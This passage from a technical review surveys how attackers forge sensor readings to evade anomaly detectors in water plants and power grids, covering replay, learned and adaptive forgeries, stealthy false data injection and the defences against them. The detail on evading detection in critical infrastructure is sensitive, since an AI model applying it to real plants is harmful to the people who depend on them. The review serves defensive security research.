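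Khojasteh and colleagues instead add noise to make the plant harder for an attacker to learn. In their simulations, noise with a variance of 9 or 16 made the attacker less successful for a given period of observation. But they warn that strong noise can speed up learning, because larger movements reveal more about how the plant behaves.

### Changing the plant or the alarm

A moving-target defence changes the system unpredictably, so the attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. If the attacker in the example knew the gain of 1.1 perfectly and the operator switched it to 0.9, the attacker's value would be off by 0.2 and the residual variance would double to 2. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues classify this and watermarking as active detection, in which the defender alters the system to reveal attacks that passive monitoring would miss.

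Most plants have no way to adjust their gain. Researchers have instead proposed switching at random between sensors, changing the electrical properties of power lines, and attaching an auxiliary system whose behaviour varies over time. According to an abstract in the research index CPS-VO, earlier work on auxiliary systems gave engineers few guidelines for building them. The abstract presents a design supported by numerical examples. Azzam and colleagues point out that modifying a plant, for instance by adding sensors, is often hard and expensive.

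An attacker who still receives the true readings during the attack can notice that the plant has changed and update the simulation. In the example, a hundred new observations would reduce the excess variance to about 0.01 again. If the plant changes its configuration once a month, the attacker would then have an accurate simulation for most of the month. The defence therefore works only if the plant changes faster than the attacker can relearn it, or if the detector can catch the mismatch just after each change.

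Another approach varies the detector's alarm threshold, which does not disturb the plant directly because the detector is outside the control loop. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, consider an attacker who knows the plant, the detector and the list of possible thresholds, but not which one is in force. The attacker can do more harm by pushing the residual higher, but risks crossing the current threshold. The defender picks the threshold at random, with probabilities chosen to balance false alarms against the expected harm from attacks.

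However, the analysis assumes that the attacker can alter only the readings and so must do harm by misleading the controller. In the learning-based attack, the attacker also sends commands to the plant, so the fake readings don't need to mislead the controller and can look as normal as the attacker's model allows. Changing the threshold hardly matters if the residuals look normal at every setting.

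Attacks that only falsify readings can still do great damage. Azzam and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor in which the attacker made the reported liquid level drift slowly away from the true one. The controller let in more liquid in response, and the reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, without the statistical detector raising an alarm. They note that some data-driven detectors might have caught this attack, though such detectors miss others. They propose continuously calculating whether an undetected attacker could drive the plant into an unsafe state, and warning the operators when this becomes likely. This method does not need to determine whether the readings are genuine, but it also gives warnings when nobody is attacking.

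### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own pattern of measurement noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) trained a classifier to tell 44 sensors apart by eight features of their noise, such as spread and frequency content. Twenty-one were industrial sensors in two water testbeds, and the rest were cheap ultrasonic sensors in a laboratory.

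| Industrial sensors | Number | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic level sensors | 3 | 90% |
| Flow meters, treatment testbed | 4 | 96% |
| Flow meters, distribution testbed | 4 | 98.2% |
| Pressure transmitters | 8 | 92.5% |
| Radar level sensors | 2 | 99% |

The groups are small, and guessing between two radar sensors would be right half the time. The result for 20 cheap ultrasonic sensors is more informative. The classifier identified 96.4% of two-minute stretches correctly, which in service would still mean about 26 wrong decisions a day for each sensor. The level sensors' fingerprints lasted through six months of tests, although Ahmed and colleagues recommend retraining after every maintenance cycle.

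For level sensors, the method worked only while the water was still, because sloshing masks the sensor's own noise. In *NoisePrint*, Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues (2018) made the sloshing part of the fingerprint. They predicted each reading with a model of the plant and classified the residual, which contains noise from both the sensor and the process. On the same kind of testbeds, they identified many sensors with more than 90% accuracy. They also detected attacks that others had designed to evade statistical detectors. In *Noise Matters*, Ahmed, Mathur and Zhou (2018) reported accuracy of up to 98%. *Checking is Believing* (2018) points out that the method needs an accurate noise measurement, so background noise in a working plant may be a problem.

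This defence is good at detecting a swapped or physically disturbed sensor but weaker against an intruder on the network. Ahmed and colleagues concede that a replayed reading keeps its original noise, and that a strong attacker could learn the noise and add it to invented readings. They argue that learning every sensor's noise would take time and might arouse suspicion. But passive listening leaves few traces, and generative models are trained to reproduce noise, though they sometimes fail, as with some generated power-grid data. A slow drift like the one in the simulated reactor may not require learning the noise, because adding a gradually growing offset to the live readings leaves most of their noise intact.

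Ahmed and colleagues therefore propose combining the fingerprint with a freshness test. A second device near the sensor would interfere with its signal at random moments, changing the noise but barely affecting the measured level. An attacker would need about a minute to recognise and imitate the change, and this delay would reveal the forgery. The test defeats a recording, but it would miss an attacker who adds an offset to the live readings, because those readings would contain the changed noise too. The plant would also need an extra device for each protected sensor.

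### What attackers have done

Stuxnet shows that saboteurs have been willing to fake readings. Its early version was built to deceive operators and avoid setting off ordinary alarms. Neither McDonald and colleagues nor Langner describes a learned detector at Natanz. It is unclear whether the valve attack did any damage.

Khojasteh and colleagues list four other well-known incidents: at the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a German steel mill and the Ukrainian power grid. None is a known case of generated readings deceiving a learned detector. At Davis-Besse, a common computer worm disabled a safety display. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders used the electricity companies' control systems to open circuit breakers, causing a blackout. All these incidents predate today's generative models, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers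 would use such models now.

Clumsy attacks are probably also overrepresented among known cases. The early version of Stuxnet sat in a public malware collection for years before anyone understood it. Langner thinks it might never have been identified without the later version, which spread widely and was much easier to spot. If a forgery succeeds, the plant's archive shows normal operation, and engineers may blame the damage on worn equipment.

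Still, there is a strong case that most attackers will not bother to forge readings. Stuxnet's makers replaced the elaborate valve attack with a simpler one. Langner judged that Stuxnet had required a state's resources, above all for intelligence and for testing on a working copy of the plant, and he expected imitators to choose easier and more plentiful targets. His forecast dates from 2013, but many industrial networks still lack authentication, and on those an intruder may be able to send a harmful command directly. Official warnings such as CISA's show how exposed the equipment is, but not what intruders do with the readings once they are inside, or how many plants have a learned detector that would force them to forge any.

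Forged readings matter more when the damage takes longer. An attacker who wants a blackout needs only minutes, and hiding the blackout is pointless. Langner interprets the valve attack at Natanz as an attempt to wear out centrifuges over repeated runs, and the simulated reactor took more than a day to overflow. In such cases, operators who saw the true readings could intervene.

A learned model makes this kind of concealment easier because the attacker can work from intercepted data instead of building a copy of the plant. The attacker still has to work out which commands will cause damage and how to get past the safety systems. At Natanz, that took detailed knowledge of the valves, pressures and rotors, and data from normal operation alone would have given a model little information about how they fail.

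## Water plants: anomaly detectors on process sensors

Researchers often use water systems to study how an intruder could deceive a learned detector at an industrial site, because the data available from these systems includes attacks. In a water network, controllers send sensor readings to a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, which stores and displays them for the whole network. The anomaly detector analyzes the readings that reach this system.

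In the attacks that Erba and colleagues tested, the intruder has already disturbed the process and alters the readings on their way to the supervisory system. The controllers still receive the true values. The forged readings hide the disturbance from the operators and the detector but do no damage themselves. The supervisory system in this study only receives data, so it adds no watermark to the commands.

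### The detector and its data

Erba and colleagues used data from two water distribution systems. BATADAL, made for a competition in 2016 and 2017, comes from a simulated network with 43 channels, which report tank levels, pressures, flows and the states of pumps and a valve. It covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The competition data already contained some forged readings, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without concealment and recorded readings every 15 minutes. The other dataset comes from WADI, the physical testbed in Singapore, which has three controllers. This dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. The study used 82 channels, with readings every second.

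The detector, which team members Taormina and Galelli had designed earlier, uses an autoencoder that has to reproduce the readings from a short code. The code is too short to hold 43 unrelated numbers, so the model has to rely on relations between the readings. For instance, if a pump is running and the meter behind it shows a normal flow, the level in the next tank should change by a roughly predictable amount. When a reading breaks such a relation, the model reconstructs it poorly, which leaves a large residual.

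The detector averages the squared residuals over all channels and over a time window of 45 minutes for BATADAL and one minute for WADI. Its designers set the alarm threshold so that 0.5% of the errors on the training data exceeded it. When attackers concealed nothing, the detector flagged 60% of the time under attack on BATADAL and 68% on WADI, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on both.

### Concealment with full write access

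The study compared three ways of hiding a disturbance. The replay attack sends readings from the same time of day on an earlier day. The learned attack uses the attacker's own autoencoder to make the disturbed readings look normal. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the detector finds the channel with the largest residual, tries other values from that channel's normal range, and repeats this until the total error falls below the threshold.

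The table gives the detector's recall against each attack, for different numbers of channels to which the attacker has write access.

| Dataset | Writable channels | Replay | Learned attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (0.60 without concealment) | 43 (all) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 25 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| WADI (0.68 without concealment) | 82 (all) | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
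| | 70 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| | 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

When the attacker could write to every channel, replaying recorded readings cut recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI, because the recordings came from normal operation. The learned attack was less effective, reducing recall to 0.14 and 0.31, respectively.

These figures count time steps, not attacks, so they understate an intruder's risk of being detected. A disturbance lasting 50 hours covers 200 sets of BATADAL readings. If a recall of 0.14 applied evenly, the detector would flag about 28 of them, compared with about two over the same period of normal operation. An operator who took the alarms seriously would probably investigate.

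### Concealment with partial write access

Replay works badly when the attacker can write only some of the channels, because the replayed readings may be inconsistent with the live ones, even if each is normal by itself. For example, a recorded tank level may stay steady while the live flow meter shows water pouring in. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 channels raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94, so partial replay made the attacks easier to detect than no concealment at all.

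The WADI results of Erba and colleagues only partly support the claim in their abstract that replay increases the number of alarms if the attacker controls less than 95% of the channels. Replay raised recall when the attacker controlled between 15 and 60 of the 82 channels. It lowered recall when the attacker controlled ten or fewer, and with 70 channels (85%) it lowered recall to 0.55.

The learned attack works better because the attacker's model takes the live readings as input, so the values it produces can fit the channels that the attacker can read but not change. On WADI, the attack did slightly better with four well-chosen channels than with all 82, probably because the model's small errors then affected fewer readings.

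But Erba and colleagues chose channels that favoured the attacker. For each disturbance, they picked the ones that the learned or adaptive attack had changed most often when it could change any channel. A real intruder is more likely to get whatever channels the compromised equipment carries. The next table shows recall when the attacker can write only the channels of a single controller.

| Attack from one controller | BATADAL | WADI |
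|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Learned, reading all channels | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Learned, reading only that controller's channels | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Replaying recorded readings from one controller's sensors lowered recall on both datasets, though only slightly on WADI. This may have worked better than replaying a similar number of scattered channels because one controller's sensors measure neighbouring parts of the process, so their recorded readings are at least consistent with each other.

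The most realistic attacker is probably an intruder who has compromised one controller and can't read the others. In this case, the learned attack removed about a third of the detections. Limited access therefore gives a plant some protection against an attacker who doesn't know the detector, but much less against one who does, as the adaptive attacker's 0.12 on WADI shows.

### How much the attacker needs to know

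Erba and colleagues also trained the learned attack on smaller amounts of normal data. With 5% of the BATADAL data, the attack reduced average recall to 0.22, compared with 0.14 when it used all the data. For 5% of the WADI data, or about 16 hours of readings, the paper reports recall inconsistently, as 0.24 in the main text and 0.50 in an appendix. Even the higher figure is well below the 0.68 without concealment.

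However, the team drew the 5% at random from the whole record. For BATADAL, this gave the attacker about 18 days of readings scattered over a year. An attacker who listened for 18 consecutive days would see the plant in fewer states, and might produce less convincing readings when the plant entered a new one.

The same forged readings also evaded detectors with different designs. Erba and colleagues tested them, without adjustment, on two other kinds of neural network trained on BATADAL: an LSTM, which processes readings in sequence, and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns. When the attacker could alter every channel, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network. This makes sense because all three detectors learn what the plant looks like in normal operation, and so does the attacker's model. Keeping the detector's design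 secret therefore gives little protection against this attack.

Finally, the team ran the detector live on WADI, using 62 sensors. In seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, a rate of about seven a day. The researchers then disturbed the process in five ways, and the detector caught four of them. When they repeated the disturbances with simulated forgeries on all channels, it caught none under either the learned or the adaptive attack. The learned attack took about five milliseconds per set of readings, which is fast enough for live use. However, the test covered only five short disturbances and gave the attacker full write access.

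### Spatial, temporal and statistical consistency

A forger with less skill may also succeed, depending on what the detector checks. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes three properties of genuine readings. Spatial consistency means sensors agree with one another at a given moment, as when the flow through a pipe matches the state of its pump. Temporal consistency means each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones, so a tank doesn't appear to empty in a second. Statistical consistency means a sensor's readings have the right average, spread and noise.

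They tested four published detectors that learn from data without a physical model of the plant. They kept their forgeries deliberately crude. One replaced every reading with the sensor's long-term average. Another drew random values with the right average and spread. They also replayed earlier readings. The table gives recall when the attacker could forge every reading the detector used.

| Detector | No concealment | Constant value | Random values | Replay |
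|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a typical pattern, one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules, 43 channels | 0.47 | below 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction from past readings, one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | below 0.01 |
| Support vector machine, three sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The detector in the first row projects a stretch of readings into a space where normal stretches form a cluster, then measures how far the stretch lands from the cluster's centre. That centre comes from the average of the training data, so a constant reading equal to the average lands close to it, even though a working tank's readings would vary.

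The rule-based detector learns rules such as "if this pump starts, that flow rises". If nothing in the plant seems to change, many of these rules are never triggered. Random values triggered rules at first because they included impossible combinations of pump and valve states. Erba and Tippenhauer then replaced the reported states with constants or with values that the detector had never seen. No rule covered the unknown values, and recall fell to 0.05. With constant values, an attacker needed to forge only four of the 43 channels to reduce recall to about 0.01.

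A constant is also the easiest signal to predict from past readings, so the third detector's residuals stayed small. The detector flagged random values because they fluctuated too much, but when the researchers halved the values' spread, recall fell below 0.01.

The support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data, resisted forgeries that used constant or random values. It takes the readings of all three sensors at one moment together with their readings 100 steps later, so it checks consistency both across sensors and over time. Erba and Tippenhauer tested this explanation by removing parts of the input. Without the later readings, the detector missed every attack in which the forger set each sensor to its median. With only one sensor, it missed all the forgeries they tried. A version they trained on normal data alone was just as resistant, so the resistance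 did not depend on the abnormal examples in the original training set.

These results are good evidence for checking sensors jointly and over time, but they don't show that this detector would work in a real plant. The test used three sensors from a simulator. Replaying all three defeated the detector completely, but recall was still 0.77 when the attacker could replay only two.

Two of the failed detectors, the rule-based and prediction-based ones, may have been somewhat stronger in their original versions. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild both from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on two testbed datasets. Still, each detector accepts a constant because of its design, and better tuning might not fix that.

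A human operator would spot most of these forgeries on a graph. A detector can score well on known attacks and still miss a forgery that is obvious to a person, because the test data contained no attack of that kind. Adding simple forgeries to the test data, as Erba and Tippenhauer recommend, would be an easy way to find such faults before a detector goes into service.

### Blind spots and the visibility margin

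Even a detector that compares sensors with one another can miss an attack that changes their readings by the same amount. Suppose two gauges measure the level of a tank. The detector computes the difference between them, while a monitoring program uses their average to judge whether the tank is too full. An intruder who lowers both readings by ten centimetres lowers the average by ten centimetres but leaves the difference unchanged. This detector would still do well in a test with random errors in single sensors, because changing either gauge alone changes the difference.

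Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, measure this weakness for any set of sensors that an intruder might control. Let b be the list of small changes the intruder makes. The matrix J describes how the detector's residuals respond, so J·b is the change in the residuals. The list u describes how the decision responds, so u·b is the harm. The visibility margin is

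Γ = min ‖J·b‖ over all b with u·b = 1

where ‖J·b‖ is the length of the list of residual changes, after scaling for noise. The intruder has to cause one unit of harm and chooses the way of doing so that disturbs the residuals least. Γ is the disturbance that remains.

For the two gauges, Γ is 0. Suppose the detector also compared their average with an estimate from the flow meters, but gave that comparison a tenth of the weight. Shifting both gauges together would then change the residuals by 0.1 for each unit of error in the average, so Γ would be 0.1. The intruder could still do some harm before the alarm sounded, but the amount would be limited.

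Each sensor the intruder controls adds directions in which the readings can move. The detector responds to only some of these directions, so it cannot detect harm to a decision that depends on one of the others. The margin depends on the decision as well as the detector, so the same set of sensors can be safe for one decision and dangerous for another. For one pair of sensors, a temperature and a vibration channel, the margin varied by a factor of several hundred across four decisions.

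Chebolu and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 channels, where separate models assessed the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of single channels. They also audited sets of one to four channels and found that the detector was blind, to first order, in 64.7% of the combinations of sensor set and decision. This calculation treats both models as linear near the plant's current state, which is accurate only for small changes.

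The number of residuals, eight in this detector, partly explains this. The intruder could change the scale and offset of each channel, which gives up to eight controls for a set of four channels. With four residuals or fewer, the larger sets gave the intruder more controls than the detector had residuals, and at least 98.9% of the combinations were blind. With all 85 possible residuals, no combination had an exact blind spot, though a harmful change may still be too small to set off the alarm.

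A low margin also doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. Chebolu and colleagues compared attacks on sets of one or two channels, none of which were exactly blind. The detector flagged about half of the attacks they designed from the margin. Attacks that aimed only for the greatest harm caused more wrong decisions, but the detector flagged at least 94.8% of these attacks. The researchers therefore use the margin to decide what to test first, and then try a full attack on the actual models.

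A defender would list the sets of sensors that one intrusion could plausibly expose, such as all those on one controller, then compute Γ for each set and each important decision and sort the results from lowest to highest. The calculation takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the list can be long. The defender then tries attacks on the sets with the lowest Γ. Where an attack succeeds, the defender can verify those sensors against an independent instrument or protect their signals. Adding an independent check can never lower the margin. In a test on crop-yield data with five sources, a detector had six harmful blind spots. A direct check on fertiliser use left two, and a further check on acreage removed those.

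In ten tests on the hydraulic rig, the researchers found a median of four successful attacks when they tested in order of margin, two when they started with the cases closest to the alarm threshold, and none when they tested in random order. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the decision depends on the sensors, also found four. But the margin also shows which changes the detector responds to weakly, and so where another check would help.

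Two detectors based on neural networks had no exact blind spots, but their margins ranged from below 0.02 to above 1,000. On a water network, where tanks and pipes create their own delays and correlations, the proportion of blind combinations could be quite different from 64.7%. In the main tests, the intruder is also assumed to know the models. When Chebolu and colleagues had the attacker use imitation models instead, the attacks kept between about a third and all of their effect.

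### Contaminated training data and shifted messages

All these attacks leave the trained detector unchanged, but an intruder who reaches the plant's archive could also corrupt the data engineers use to train the next version. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore. They added attack readings to the training data as if they were normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original data.

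Each detector's F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine, and a perfect detector scores 1. With 1% contamination, an LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.88, the best score on clean data, to about 0.44. Three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell even further. A support vector machine and a detector based on principal component analysis, a much simpler way to summarise correlations, started at about 0.81 and never lost more than 0.07.

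A plant that can't confirm its archived readings are free of attacks may therefore be better off with a detector that scores a little worse on clean data. However, for most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random, so one reading could go into the training set and another taken a second later into the test set. The contaminated training data could contain near-copies of the attacks in the test, which probably made the nearest-neighbour detectors look worse than they would against a new attack. The LSTM autoencoder's test data stayed in time order, but its contaminating samples came from the random split, so it may have had the same problem.

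Many detectors of malicious network traffic sort messages into fixed time windows and analyse each window. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) showed that an attacker can sometimes escape detection by shifting messages slightly in time, so that they fall into neighbouring windows. This hid most of the malicious activity for some types of attack and almost none for others. Part of the success came from windows that the shift left empty. Checks for clock drift caught most of the larger shifts but few of the small ones. The tests used network traffic rather than process readings. A process detector that averages over time might have a similar weakness, but its sensors usually report at regular intervals, which should make a shifted message easier to notice.

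### What testbeds cannot show about working plants

SWaT produces about five gallons of treated water a minute and is much smaller than a city's treatment plant. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this small plant was complicated enough that some attacks its researchers designed had no effect. Designing attacks took so much time that the dataset contains only 36, recorded over four days. Recall on this dataset measures how well a detector finds the attacks that the dataset's makers thought of and could carry out.

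Umer and colleagues used the dataset to automatically generate more than 100,000 candidate attack patterns. Defenders can test against more patterns as a result, but the patterns derive from the same 36 attacks. When the team tried some of them on the testbed, several described a state the plant was already in, and at least one other had no visible effect.

The normal data are limited too. WADI's 14 days are too short to show how a detector behaves when demand changes with the seasons, or when staff replace a pump. BATADAL covers a year, but its readings come from a simulator, so the relations between them are probably cleaner than in a network with leaks and worn meters. With messier data, engineers would have to raise the detector's threshold to avoid false alarms, and it would miss more attacks. But the attacker's model would also have more to learn. It isn't clear which effect would be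 larger, so the recall figures from testbeds could be too high or too low for a working plant.

The experiments also don't measure how hard it is to get write access. The researchers chose which channels the attacker could change, and that choice affected the results more than almost anything else. An operator would have to work out which channels an attacker could change at each plant, based on the network layout and the protections on each controller.

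Outside researchers often can't fill these gaps. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they worked with classify their controller code as confidential and don't share it even with security contractors. Operators will usually let contractors collect data passively, and often provide a test facility that runs the same control logic as the plant. A contractor could therefore measure false alarms on real readings and try the attacks at the test facility, where an overflowing tank would do less harm.

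## Power grids: generated measurements and state estimation

Power companies know the equations that relate the meter readings on their grid, so they can calculate how well a set of readings fits those equations. The learned detectors in water plants lack this check. To stay hidden, an intruder must send fake readings that satisfy the equations and also look normal to any learned detector.

### State estimation and the residual test

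A grid's control centre receives readings of voltages and power flows from meters at places such as substations. Software uses these noisy readings to infer the voltage at every bus (a point where lines meet), a process called state estimation. Each voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which describes the timing of the alternating current relative to a reference point. Together, the voltages determine the flow on every line and the demand at every bus. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) explains that operators use the result to work out what would happen if, for instance, a generator broke down.

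In a simplified linear model, m measurements z depend on n state variables x:

z = Hx + e

The matrix H follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is meter noise. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes Hx̂ fit the readings best. What is left over for each meter is its residual rᵢ. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of that meter's noise, the total misfit is

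J = Σ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²

With Gaussian noise, J averages m − n. The standard test, designed to find broken meters, raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold that normal readings exceed only, say, 5% of the time.

Suppose a power station feeds two towns, B and C, and a third line joins the towns. The lines are identical. B uses 30 megawatts (MW) and C uses 60, so 50 MW flow from the station to C, 40 MW from the station to B, and 10 MW from B on to C. In the linear model, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. The direct flow to C must therefore equal the sum of the other two flows.

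Three meters measure the flows, each with 1 MW of noise. If the first reading differs from the sum of the other two by d, the software spreads this mismatch equally over the three meters, and J = d²/3. The alarm threshold for J is 3.84 at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Readings (MW) | Station to C | Station to B | B to C | d | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 51 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One meter falsified | 56 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
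| Three meters falsified to fit | 56 | 35 | 20 | 1 | 0.33 |

The last row moves 15 MW of demand from B to C on the operators' screens. The station's output, the total demand and J all look the same as before.

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that this works on any grid in the linear model. If the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the software's best estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

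z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one. The attacker can choose c freely and so make the estimate as wrong as they like. This is a blind spot like that of the two tank gauges that an intruder lowers together.

An attacker who can falsify more than m − n meters, whichever they are, can always find such a change. Often far fewer are enough. On a simulated 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten could in most cases give one state variable a chosen wrong value. But the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids, so the attack may achieve less against the nonlinear estimation that operators also use.

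### From grid plans to past measurements

The attacker in this proof must know H, which Liu, Ning and Reiter considered a strong requirement because companies normally keep the information in guarded control centres, and it changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes equipment out of service.

A generative attack can work without H, because recorded measurements reflect the equations. Someone who recorded the three flows in the example for a few days would notice, without a map of the lines, that the first was always close to the sum of the other two. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes an attack that works from measurements. The attacker still needs write access to the meters' reports, and new recordings when the layout changes.

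Some generators learn these relations much better than others. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 of them, including GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models. On a linear 14-bus grid, every generator got at least 86.6% of its fakes past the residual test. A learned detector, an autoencoder that processes readings in sequence, caught all the fakes from 19 of the generators and about 93% of those from the last one. But on a nonlinear version of the same grid, the best generators got more than 90% of their fakes past both checks.

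On a 30-bus grid, some generative models scaled their output incorrectly, so their fake measurements did not satisfy the grid equations. For several of these models, only about 2% of the fakes passed the residual test. Projecting the output to satisfy the equations raised the pass rate to 100%, as the proof implies. However, the projection requires the measurement matrix H, so an attacker who had only past measurements could not do it.

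Razzaque and Hira also give a reason to distrust some earlier success rates. Previous work on the 30-bus grid used different units for the normal readings and the attacks, so the two differed by a factor of about 1,600 and the threshold was meaningless. Their own evidence on whether inside knowledge helps attackers is confusing. They write in the abstract that attackers who know less about the grid are less stealthy, yet their generated data mostly moved further from the reference data as the generators received more of H.

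### A learned attack on a 300-bus grid

Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, tested an attacker who controls some of the sensors and has only those sensors' past and present readings. They simulated a standard grid with 300 buses, 69 generators and 411 branches, using the nonlinear equations. Total demand followed a year of hourly figures from PJM, a large US grid operator, and they divided it among the buses using invented profiles. Only 87 buses had sensors, since few operators can afford to put them everywhere.

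The attacker first uses regression to estimate how the measured power responds to the measured voltages. A GAN's generator then proposes changes to the readings. Its training penalises changes that break the estimated relations and uses a second network to make the altered readings resemble normal past ones. The attacker does not need a map of the grid or access to the detectors.

The ten learned detectors included neural networks that account for which buses are connected, and simpler models such as random forests. The team trained them on labelled examples of normal operation and of eight kinds of attack, including this one, and set each detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows evasion, the share of attacked readings that a detector misses.

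| Sensors the attacker controls | Evasion, mean of ten learned detectors | Evasion, residual test | Misperceived load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 87 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 16.1% |
| 26 of 87 | 87.9% | 86.8% | 19.7% |
| 52 of 87 | 88.6% | 87.9% | 22.8% |
| 87 of 87 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 30.6% |

Averaged over the four levels of access, the attack evaded the learned detectors 84.28% of the time and produced a misperception of 22.31%. Misperception is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, divided by total demand. A megawatt that seems to move from one town to another therefore counts twice. In the three-line example, moving 15 of 90 MW would count as 33%. On the 300-bus grid, the errors added up to about 4.11 gigawatts, so roughly half that much demand appeared to be in the wrong place.

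Nine sensors were enough to produce most of this effect. This is worse for operators than the results from water systems, where an attacker who didn't know the detector did much less well with only a few channels. One reason may be that each grid sensor reports the voltage, the power entering the bus and the flows on all adjoining lines, so an attacker who controls one sensor can change all of these together.

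Three of the ten detectors also received a measure of how well the readings fit the nonlinear grid equations. This helped against crude attacks. When the attacker scaled the power readings up or down at random, one type of network missed 90% of the attacks without the measure and 5% with it. But the learned attack still evaded the best of these three detectors 73.80% of the time.

These detectors were trained on examples of the attack, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. They did flag 15.7% of attacked hours, about three times the 5.4% rate for normal hours. Over a full day of tampering, an average detector would raise about four alarms instead of one. One such day would hardly stand out, but an operator who counted alarms over a week or two might notice the increase.

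### Staying hidden and doing harm

Attacks that change almost nothing are the easiest to hide, so Razzaque and Hira also ranked their generators by the size of the fakes. This kept a harmless generator from ranking first just because it evaded detection. Larger changes are easier to detect, and in the 300-bus study the learned detectors caught nearly all the attacks from two rival generators that produced misperceptions of 150% and 190% of total demand.

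Islam and colleagues compared attacks by multiplying each one's misperception by its evasion rate. Their learned attack averaged 18.69%, and the best competitor averaged 5.61%. An attack can score high on this measure even if detectors usually catch it. When the attacker controlled all 87 sensors, one of the two rival generators scored 22.40%, close to the learned attack's 23.93%, although the detectors missed only about one in nine of the rival's fakes.

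An inaccurate state estimate is also far from causing damage. The errors at different buses largely cancelled, so the estimate of total demand was off by only about 30 MW on average. The team did not simulate how the control centre would adjust the power stations in response.

*N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did simulate this step, on an invented 2,000-bus grid covering Texas. The attacker tries to overload a line by making operators think that demand lies elsewhere. The operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even if any one component fails, so lines normally carry much less than they could. In one test, the busiest component was a transformer at 77% of its rating. The simplified model of the control centre used to design the attack predicted an overload there, but the real flow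 did not change, because the false demand affected none of the limits that constrained the operators' plan.

Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control centre's software. This attacker still could not overload any line on the intact grid. In 8 of 25 cases, they could cause a line to overload, mostly by less than 10%, if another particular line failed. A line takes time to heat up, so operators might well fix the fault before it overheats. An attacker who can also make a line fail has little need of false readings, because they may be able to black out the grid by disconnecting several lines, as the intruders in Ukraine did with circuit breakers.

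Smaller changes to the reported demand are harder to notice, but the attacker has to spread them over more of the grid and therefore control more measurements. In one example that limited the change at each bus to 10%, the attacker had to falsify the state of 250 buses, which required controlling measurements at more than 800 buses, about two-fifths of the grid.

The generator in the 300-bus attack changes the apparent demand in ways that look normal, but its training neither specifies a line to overload nor rewards harm. To overload a line, the attacker would have to target the changes, which would probably make them easier to detect. The 84% evasion rate is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a blackout. But Chu and colleagues studied only overloads, on one invented grid. False demand could also lead operators to run expensive power stations unnecessarily or hold reserves in the wrong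 region, and the attacker might not have to be as precise to cause those problems.

### The missing noise in generated readings

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that some generated readings fit the grid equations too well. The standard residual test misses these readings because it flags only those that fit badly.

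State estimation separates the noise in genuine readings from the variation that fits the grid equations. Near a given operating point, the normal residual is r = Se, where e is the noise and S is the matrix that removes any change of the form Hc. The residual therefore excludes the effect of power demand, which causes most of the variation in the raw readings.

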